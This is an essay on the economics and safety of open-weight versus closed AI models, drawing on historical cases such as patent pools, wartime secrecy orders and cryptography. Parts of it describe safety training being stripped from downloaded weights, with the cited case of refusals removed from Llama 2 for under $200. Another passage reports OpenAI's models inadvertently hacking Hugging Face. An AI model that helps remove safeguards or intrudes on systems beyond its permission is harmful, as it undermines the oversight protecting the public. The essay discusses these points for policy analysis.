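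Customers paid some of that difference for better answers, since many were using closed models that no open model could match. But they also paid more for closed models when a cheaper open model had the same test scores. They may value reliability or support, or they may not have got around to switching. The discount on open models can also be smaller. RedMonk put Kimi K3 at about half the cost of Claude Opus 4.8.

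Competition between closed developers has also lowered prices. According to Korinek and Vipra, OpenAI cut the price of a given amount of text by 92% in less than 20 months after releasing GPT-4, while making the model better and faster. It often released an update soon after a competitor took first place in a popular ranking. Competition explains only part of the fall in prices, because better chips and software also made models cheaper to run.

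Market shares have moved quickly. At the end of 2023, OpenAI's models accounted for 69% of spending on generative AI, including the 30% that customers spent through Microsoft. For *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed about 500 American companies. It estimated that Anthropic had 40% of businesses' spending on language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Open models' share of business use had fallen from 19% to 11% in a year. The two sets of figures cover different markets, but both show that a few companies take most of the money, and together they suggest that the leader's position is far from secure.

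### What investors seem to expect

To infer investors' beliefs, Björkegren tracked financial markets from 15 trading days before to 15 days after each of 23 open and 24 closed AI model releases between late 2022 and 2025. Yields on 30-year US government bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed releases and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around open ones.

Long-term yields can rise when more companies want to borrow. Björkegren suggests that open models may let many kinds of firms invest in AI, whereas large technology companies can pay for much of their own investment. But yields could also rise because investors expect faster growth or greater danger, and the study's evidence cannot distinguish between these explanations.

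The result is also fragile, because the 47 windows of about six weeks overlap heavily in a period of roughly three years. Björkegren's method accounts for the overlap by assuming that the effects of different releases add up. In some tests, the rise around open releases was hard to distinguish from the general trend, though the difference between open and closed releases was more robust.

Share prices would be better evidence about who will profit, but the results are inconclusive. In 2023 and 2024, shares in Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta did worse around open releases than around closed ones. The pattern was weaker over the whole period, and it slightly reversed for Google and Amazon. Many of the differences could be due to chance.

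On January 27, 2025, a week after DeepSeek released its open model R1, Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value, a one-day record. Investors feared that cheaper training would reduce demand for chips. If they had expected open models to shift profits to chipmakers, Nvidia's shares should have risen. The shares recovered within months as companies kept buying chips, so the initial drop was a poor guide to chip demand.

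### The sewing-machine pool

Leading companies can also protect their profits through agreements with one another. In the early 1850s, several American companies held patents that anyone making a good sewing machine needed, and they kept suing each other. In 1856 they formed a patent pool, the Sewing Machine Combination. Members could use each other's patents, and outsiders could license all of them together.

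The sewing machine patent pool lowered licence fees for both members and outsiders, but it put outsiders at a disadvantage to the members they competed with. A licence for Elias Howe's patent alone had cost $25 a machine, as Moser reports, while the pool charged members $5 and outsiders $15 for all its patents. Members also faced fewer lawsuits. The $10 difference in fees was a fifth of the price of a machine that sold for $50.

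Patenting fell after the pool formed and rose again only after it ended in 1877. Members needed fewer patents to defend themselves in court, so the fall alone doesn't show that improvement slowed. Moser and Ryan Lampe therefore collected sewing speeds, in stitches per minute, from old catalogues and trade cards. Speeds improved more slowly soon after the pool formed and faster again after it ended. In Britain, which had no pool, sewing-machine patents kept growing as a share of all patents until the early 1870s and did not jump after 1877. A temporary shortage of ideas among inventors everywhere is therefore unlikely to explain the slowdown.

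To avoid the higher fee, some new companies outside the pool used a technology that people in the industry already knew was worse. These companies were more likely to fail than other entrants.

Lampe and Moser, in *Do Patent Pools Encourage Innovation?*, found a similar effect across 20 American industries in the 1930s, when the government was more tolerant of patent pools. Patenting fell by 16% after a pool formed. The decline came mainly from pools that combined competing technologies, whose owners would otherwise have tried to outdo each other.

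Frontier AI developers have no such pool. The nearest equivalent would be an agreement to let each other train on their models' answers while charging outsiders more. Because their models compete directly, such an agreement would resemble the pools that did the most harm. Sequoia's plan for licensed distillation would carry the same risk of harm if developers set the terms together, but much less if each set its own.

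Developers can also limit competition without patents. Korinek and Vipra report that OpenAI asked investors in its October 2024 funding round not to back its rivals. The same year, Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI and paid it $650 million for a licence. The deal interested competition authorities because it looked like a disguised takeover.

### Do open weights prevent monopoly?

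Open weights make it very hard for one company to monopolise an ability that an open model already has. If a closed developer raises its price for summarising documents, customers can switch to any company with enough chips to run an open-weight model. Open weights limit prices less for abilities that only the newest closed models have, and they don't help a new competitor pay for training a better model.

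The price difference between closed and open models of similar ability suggests that many customers don't switch readily, which gives closed developers some power over prices. A large market share alone does not prove that a company has this power, because its customers might leave as soon as it tried to overcharge them. The three companies that took 88% of spending in Menlo's survey, for example, may just have had the best models.

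Giving technology away can also strengthen a company that controls a complementary asset. Google lets anyone copy the core code of Android, which runs on most of the world's smartphones, but it keeps control of its app store. Manufacturers that wanted the store also had to install Google's search app. In 2018 the European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion for this and related practices, and a court later reduced the fine to €4.125 billion. An AI company with a popular phone, search engine or office program could give away its model and profit from controlling how people reach it.

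Closed developers also have reasons to acquire such assets. Economic Policy's *AI monopolies*, which summarises an earlier draft by Korinek and Vipra, warns that these developers will increasingly want to combine with suppliers of chips and data and with makers of consumer products. Google already designs chips, rents out computing and reaches billions of people through search. This makes it better placed than EMI was and means that cheap open models would threaten only part of its business.

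### Do profits move to chips and clouds?

Chipmakers profit from AI. In the year to January 2025, Nvidia earned $72.9 billion on revenue of $130.5 billion. But open weights did not create its dominance. Closed models also need chips, and one estimate from February 2024 put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre graphics chips at 98%, at a time when most spending on generative AI went to OpenAI's closed models.

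Open weights could still help Nvidia keep its position. Artzi (2026) points out in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that Nvidia benefits if many companies train and run models and none is large enough to develop its own chips. Google is large enough, and a market with several companies like it would give Nvidia more competition.

Cloud companies' profits are less certain. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) counts future spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, including equipment, energy and long leases. Because of the boom, Alphabet and Meta are spending more cash than they bring in. If the companies build too much, computing will stop being scarce, and by Teece's reasoning its owners will no longer capture much of the profit. Customers would gain instead, as the public did when railway companies went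 bankrupt and left their tracks behind.

### Who would pay for the next model?

The more serious worry is that open weights will leave too little money for frontier research. Francis (2026) writes that research and training can account for more than half of a major developer's computing costs. Suppose a developer spends $60 on research and training for every $40 on serving customers. It has to charge $100 to cover both, while a company that serves a downloaded open-weight model can charge a little over $40. The closed developer can stay in business only if customers will pay more than twice as much for its model.

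Francis, who runs an AI company that sells to police forces, wants the US government to help pay for frontier models if the market does not. He also says this help may be unnecessary because customers may prefer American models or the personality of the model they already use.

Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, asks who would pay for open models, since volunteers can donate code but not the computing power for a large training run. If open-weight developers rely heavily on distillation, they depend on spending by the companies they undercut, so a fall in frontier investment would slow open models too.

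It is unclear whether open releases pay for themselves. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, used Hugging Face data to estimate that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. They attribute the rest to long-term gains, because developers learn from what others build on a model and use this to improve the next one. However, they assume that companies choose the level of openness that is best for them, so they would attribute any shortfall in short-term revenue to long-term benefits, even if a company was relying on subsidies or making a mistake.

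There was little sign in 2026 that frontier models were short of funding. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year when open-weight models were only months behind, and investors kept funding closed developers. But those investors were paying for profits they expected later, some of which depend on how much customers will pay for a model once a free one can match it. If open-weight models do reduce the money available for frontier development, developers should cut spending on new models while people's use of AI keeps growing. If spending and use both fell, that would point to weak demand for AI instead.

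## Safety when dangerous capabilities can be copied

Most of the historical evidence on diffusion measures patents, output, exports or profits, not harm. In Moser and Voena's count of chemical patents, a better poison gas would have counted the same as a better dye. A study of German inventiveness would likewise record the discovery of tabun, the first nerve agent, as a success. A chemist at IG Farben discovered it in 1936 while looking for insecticides.

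Economic studies also report averages, but many fears about AI are about rare disasters. Suppose that releasing a model's weights brings users $10 billion in benefits but might allow an attack that costs $5 trillion. On average, the release does more good than harm only if it raises the chance of the attack by less than one in 500. Nobody can estimate such a small chance reliably, so measuring the benefits more precisely would not settle whether the release does more good than harm.

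Cases in which governments or scientists withheld knowledge because they thought it dangerous are more relevant.

### Secret patents in the Second World War

In July 1940 Congress let the US Patent Office order inventors to keep an application secret if publishing it might harm public safety or defence. Four agencies reviewed applications, and a recommendation from any one of them was enough for a secrecy order. An inventor who received an order could offer the invention to the government, but could not appeal, obtain a patent or tell anyone else about it without permission. An inventor who broke the order could face two years in prison and a $10,000 fine.

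The office issued about 11,200 orders during the war, roughly one for every 25 applications. They covered fields such as radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. In November 1945 the office cancelled nearly all of them at once. Fewer than 800 remained at the end of the year, mostly on nuclear inventions.

Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used this mass cancellation to estimate how secrecy affected follow-on invention. Simply comparing secret and public patents would be misleading, because officials had picked important inventions to keep secret. The length of secrecy depended on the filing date. An application filed in 1940 could stay secret for five years, while one filed in early 1945 stayed secret only for months. Gross therefore compared secret patents with public ones from the same field and year, then checked whether they did relatively worse the longer they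 had been hidden.

Among owners without government research contracts, later inventors' patents were nearly 15% more likely to cite a secret patent filed in 1945 than one filed in 1940. The difference came from citing patents filed three or four years after the secret ones, and then it faded, so secrecy seems to have delayed follow-on work without permanently suppressing the ideas. Patents that officials had reviewed but left public showed no such pattern. But the Patent Office began printing citations only in 1947, so the data miss the earliest follow-on work.

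Secrecy also kept products off the market and pushed some firms out of their fields. Gross searched Du Pont's catalogues for 572 new chemical terms and found almost none of the terms from secret patents in the 1944 and 1946 editions. By 1949, those terms appeared about as often as the others. Small firms with a large share of their patent applications sealed became less likely to patent in the same fields and remained so until at least 1960.

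Gross found no loss of follow-on invention among government research contractors, possibly because they could ask permission to share a secret invention with trusted suppliers. Secrecy may therefore reduce follow-on invention less when the people best able to build on an invention are allowed to see it. But contractors also had a government customer, which gave them a reason to keep working whatever the Patent Office did.

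The secrecy orders seem to have kept the inventions out of print. Gross took 1,143 word stems that first appeared in patent titles during the war and traced them through other patents and Google's scanned books. Stems from secret patents were no more common than the other stems until 1945, when their use jumped. Other wartime security rules probably helped. Published books also cannot show what spies had learned.

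### Hiding the atomic bomb

In 1940 American physicists agreed to stop publishing important work on nuclear fission. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed in 1942 that their papers had stopped appearing in journals, and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. Soviet spies learned much more. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed on the design of the plutonium bomb, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy in 1949. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet program a year or two.

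The design of an atomic bomb became harder to keep secret as physics advanced. Between 1964 and 1967, an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design one from public sources, and they produced a credible design. Yet nuclear weapons spread much less than people expected. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, and today nine do.

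Control of materials has probably done more than secrecy about designs to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Plants that enrich uranium or make plutonium are expensive, slow to build and hard to hide. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* points out that enforcing nonproliferation still took decades of diplomacy, international inspectors and even military confrontation. Limits on chips can similarly slow the training of new AI models, but they do much less to control weights that are already public.

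### Cryptographers and the NSA

Cryptography, the making and breaking of codes, was largely government work until the 1970s. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford described how strangers could communicate secretly without first sharing a key. The next year three researchers at MIT found a practical method, RSA, which much of the internet still relies on.

In July 1977 an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, warned a professional society that publishing cryptography research might violate arms-export law. The agency said he had acted on his own. MIT temporarily stopped mailing out the RSA paper, and Hellman presented two students' papers himself on the advice of Stanford's lawyers. In 1978 the government used the peacetime successor to the 1940 law to order secrecy for a cipher device invented by George Davida,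 a professor in Wisconsin. He protested, and the government withdrew the order within months. The two sides eventually settled on voluntary review, in which researchers could show the NSA a paper before publishing it.

Suppressing the new methods would probably not have kept them secret for long. British government mathematicians had discovered them by 1973 and told nobody outside government, but American academics found them independently within four years.

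Researchers at IBM discovered differential cryptanalysis, a way of breaking codes, in 1974 and kept it secret at the NSA's request. Academics did not publish it until 1990. IBM had meanwhile used the discovery to strengthen the American standard cipher, so the secret also protected ordinary users.

In the 1990s the American government tried to restrict exports of strong encryption software. The programmer Phil Zimmermann got around the rules by publishing his source code as a book, which people could legally take abroad and scan. The government dropped most of the restrictions in 2000.

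### AI finds weaknesses in encryption

In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital-signature scheme, and the other was a new attack on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither threatened a system in use. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought the timing could hardly be better. The world is replacing its older public-key encryption with "post-quantum" methods, meant to withstand quantum computers, and can still reject a weak candidate.

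In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the American post-quantum standards. They told the government, restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods. They now plan to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, several years early.

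*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause this research, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal it. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all paused it, according to a Reuters story carried by Geo News (*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). The NSA is also considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive work and a first look at important findings. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal rules.

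The case for secrecy is stronger now than it was in 1977 because the current dispute is over ways to break the tools that protect people's messages, not over such a tool itself. Most of the need for secrecy should also end once people have switched to a replacement, which already exists. But switching does not protect messages that an enemy has already recorded and could decrypt after learning the method.

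Critics object mainly to stopping the search. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) accepts careful disclosure but argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from finding the same things. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. Geo News reports that a clearance rule could also shut foreign cryptographers out of their own work.

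The critics' argument is stronger because two companies made such discoveries separately, so a third elsewhere may soon do the same. The 90-day estimate is less persuasive, because it compares released models and these discoveries came from unreleased ones. On balance, withholding the methods is easier to justify than halting the research, because defenders know they must hurry only as a result of that research.

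### Nobody can recall a release

In 2023 Anthropic's Dario Amodei told the US Senate why open release worried him. A company that runs its own model can watch for misuse, cut off a user or change what the model will do, but it can't do this for copies that others hold once it has published the weights.

The safeguards on those copies are also easy to remove. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and many closed developers add separate filters that check questions and answers. Someone who downloads the weights can leave out the filters and train away the refusals with a small number of examples in which the model complies. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues trained away the refusals in the largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200.

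*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research showing that people who adapt a model for harmless purposes can weaken its safeguards by accident, and that standard tests often miss the change. Licences offer little protection either. Meta's licence for Llama prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used the model anyway.

In a January 2026 essay, Amodei explained why he worries most about biology. A mass killing requires both the will and the ability, and until now the few people with the ability have rarely had the will. A model that coaches angry amateurs through each step could give the ability to people who have the will. Defenders must stop every one of them, because a single successful attack could kill many people.

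Having more developers makes this harder to manage. Suppose 20 developers each have a 2% chance a year of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe to publish. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one developer makes this mistake in a given year is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%. Careful decisions by the other developers do not undo it. A closed developer can make the same mistake, but it can usually limit the damage by withdrawing the model.

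### What can go wrong with closed models

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* accepts that developers cannot control weights once they are published. It still opposes a ban, arguing that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparable models to find weaknesses and practise their response. It also argues that outsiders can examine open models, while closed models may fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. OpenAI and Google signed the letter, although both keep their best models closed.

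An incident in July 2026 supports the warning about closed models. OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Theft of a closed model's weights could be worse than an open release in one respect. If the owner doesn't notice the theft, the thief has the model without its safeguards, while most defenders have no access to it and don't know they need to prepare.

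The comparison with open-source software is less convincing. A programmer who finds a flaw in Linux can read the faulty line and correct it, and most users want the correction. Nobody can read a model's billions of weights that way. Researchers can run experiments on open weights that a closed service would not allow, and they may find a dangerous flaw. But even if a corrected version is released, people who want to exploit the flaw will keep the old file.

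Concentrating control also creates a political danger. A company or government that controls the only very capable models can decide who may use them, read what users ask and keep the best abilities for itself. It may do so without public debate, and citizens cannot challenge decisions they don't know about. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He considers the handling of the encryption discoveries smart and proactive, but compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime".

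Open weights are a partial remedy because they protect people better against losing access to AI than against a much stronger opponent. A newspaper or a small country with its own copy of a model can keep using it even if the US government or a developer objects. But a government with 100,000 chips can do far more with the same model than a newspaper with ten.

### A lead as time to prepare

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Toner accepts that advanced AI could help terrorists or hackers cause great harm, but rejects trying to indefinitely prevent such abilities from spreading. Toner argues that closed models' lead over open ones is valuable as an "adaptation buffer", a period when people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can strengthen their defences.

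The argument depends on how quickly the cost of a given ability falls. Suppose the first model that can do something dangerous costs $100 million to train, and the cost of matching it drops by two thirds each year. After four years that cost is about $1.2 million, so a government trying to stop anyone from training such a model would have to watch far more people. Toner compares this to a world in which a bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to investigate anyone with a large plot of land.

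The value of a lead also depends on how fast defenders can act. Suppose an open-weight model matches a dangerous ability six months after a closed model first has it. A bank that needs four months to replace its vulnerable software is ready in time. A hospital that needs nine months is exposed for three. In general, if defenders start s months after the closed model appears, need d months and have a gap of g months, their exposure is:

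s + d − g

They are safe if the result is zero or less. If the hospital wastes two months before it starts, it is exposed for five.

Extending the gap to nine months would protect a hospital that starts at once, but it would also give the leading developer three more months without a free competitor. In the earlier example, a developer earned an extra $400 million a month while it was ahead, so those three months would be worth $1.2 billion. Developers therefore have a financial reason to exaggerate the danger of open models, even when the danger is real. Three months' advance warning would protect the hospital just as well without prolonging anyone's lead. Toner recommends both testing models early to forecast dangerous abilities and delaying the spread of some of them for a limited time.

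The formula assumes that attackers cannot use the closed model in the meantime, although some will steal it or trick it into helping. Toner adds that the strategy might also fail if several threats arrive at once, or if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. She excludes the risk that AI systems escape human control, because people have no experience of adapting to that.

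*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) similarly urges governments to reduce the harm that a given AI capability does once it has spread. The paper notes that restricting development becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it also blocks beneficial uses. But adaptation has costs too, such as replacing equipment, and these fall on hospitals and water companies that gained nothing from a dangerous model's release rather than on the developer that published it.

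### Evidence from hacking and biology

The evidence of danger is strongest for hacking. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.AI, could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack. Open-source projects often publish corrected code before they release the new version, and attackers can use the correction to find the flaw. Skilled people could already do this, but a cheap model lets many more try.

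Browser makers can respond by shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it. A hospital scanner is much harder to protect if nobody can update it without the manufacturer's approval. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in August more than 100 companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks using AI. That timeline is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate that open-weight models are six to seven months behind in this field. Many of these companies sell security products or AI, so they benefit if customers take the warning seriously, but the Firefox result suggests that the warning is justified.

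The evidence on biology is less clear. In early 2025 OpenAI said, based on its own evaluations, that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) later tested 153 novices in a real laboratory, randomly giving some access to AI models and the others only ordinary internet searches. Access to AI made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of tasks.

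Only about 5% of participants with AI and 7% of those without completed the set of tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The group with AI did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. The result fits the history of tacit knowledge, since a good explanation does not give someone steady hands or the experience to see why an experiment failed. But the trial used models from mid-2025, and today's are much more capable. We can also learn little from it about people who already have laboratory training and need help with only one difficult step.

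Defences against biological attacks are slow to build. Even the fastest Covid vaccine was first authorised nearly 11 months after the virus's genome was published, and most people waited longer for a dose. A lead of three to seven months is too short to develop a vaccine in response to a new capability. Governments would have to prepare earlier, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment.

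### Releasing models by tested risk

Özcan and colleagues propose that test results should determine how openly a developer releases a model. The developer would publish the weights only with credible evidence that people can manage the risks. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* makes a related case for restricting particular abilities, for example by limiting who can use a model and filtering its answers.

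According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI said in September 2026 that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability and that only trusted testers would get its strongest abilities in that area at first. This resembles the wartime arrangement under which contractors could share secret inventions with trusted suppliers. Restricting access gives some defenders a head start, but a small charity or a foreign hospital may struggle to qualify as a trusted tester.

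Tests for an open release must account for how people will modify the model afterwards. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in 2025, it trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and judged that even this version did not reach OpenAI's "high" risk level. Testing only the ordinary version, with its refusals intact, would have shown much less about the danger.

Testers also have to decide what to compare a model with. Many supporters of openness would ask how much danger it adds to what people can already download. This comparison is sensible for a single release, since withholding a model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is available, but over many releases it can permit a large increase in danger. If each new model is 5% more dangerous than the last, 15 releases more than double the danger, although each increase looks small. A fixed limit on danger avoids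 this, but a developer that respects it may lose users to one that does not.

AI companies have no common standard for which models are too dangerous to release. Özcan and colleagues note that one company can publish a model that another would withhold. A government could impose a standard at home, but a foreign developer could still publish its model's weights. A national rule would therefore delay the spread of dangerous capabilities mainly when the country's own developers are well ahead.

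The law on secret patents shows one way to limit such powers. The wartime secrecy orders had no expiry date, and inventors could not appeal them. According to Gross, a 1951 law introduced an appeal and made orders lapse after a year unless an agency renewed them. A restriction on model weights could work the same way, and officials would have to show each year that defenders still needed the time. Otherwise, a delay meant to be temporary could end up protecting the leading developers permanently.

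### One file, many abilities

The right delay varies greatly between abilities. Summarising documents poses little danger, so safety gives hardly any reason to withhold a model that is good only at that. Delaying a model that can find software flaws helps if maintainers use the delay to find and fix those flaws first. After that, wide access helps smaller defenders too. New methods for breaking old encryption are worth withholding until most users have switched to newer encryption. The case for long restrictions is strongest in biology, because the possible harm is so great and the defences are slow, even though there is only weak evidence that current models help novices in the laboratory.

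A closed developer can apply these different rules to one model. It can let everyone summarise documents, give security teams extra abilities and block dangerous questions about viruses. An open-weight developer publishes all of the model's abilities together, so it should base its decision to release the weights on the most dangerous ability.

Developers can leave dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. In 2025 researchers at EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute removed texts related to biological threats from the training data of their models. The models' general abilities hardly suffered, and they resisted extensive attempts to teach them the missing material. But they could still use such information if someone supplied it in a prompt, and the experiment used only small models. The method would also be hard to apply to hacking, because repairing software requires understanding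 how it breaks.
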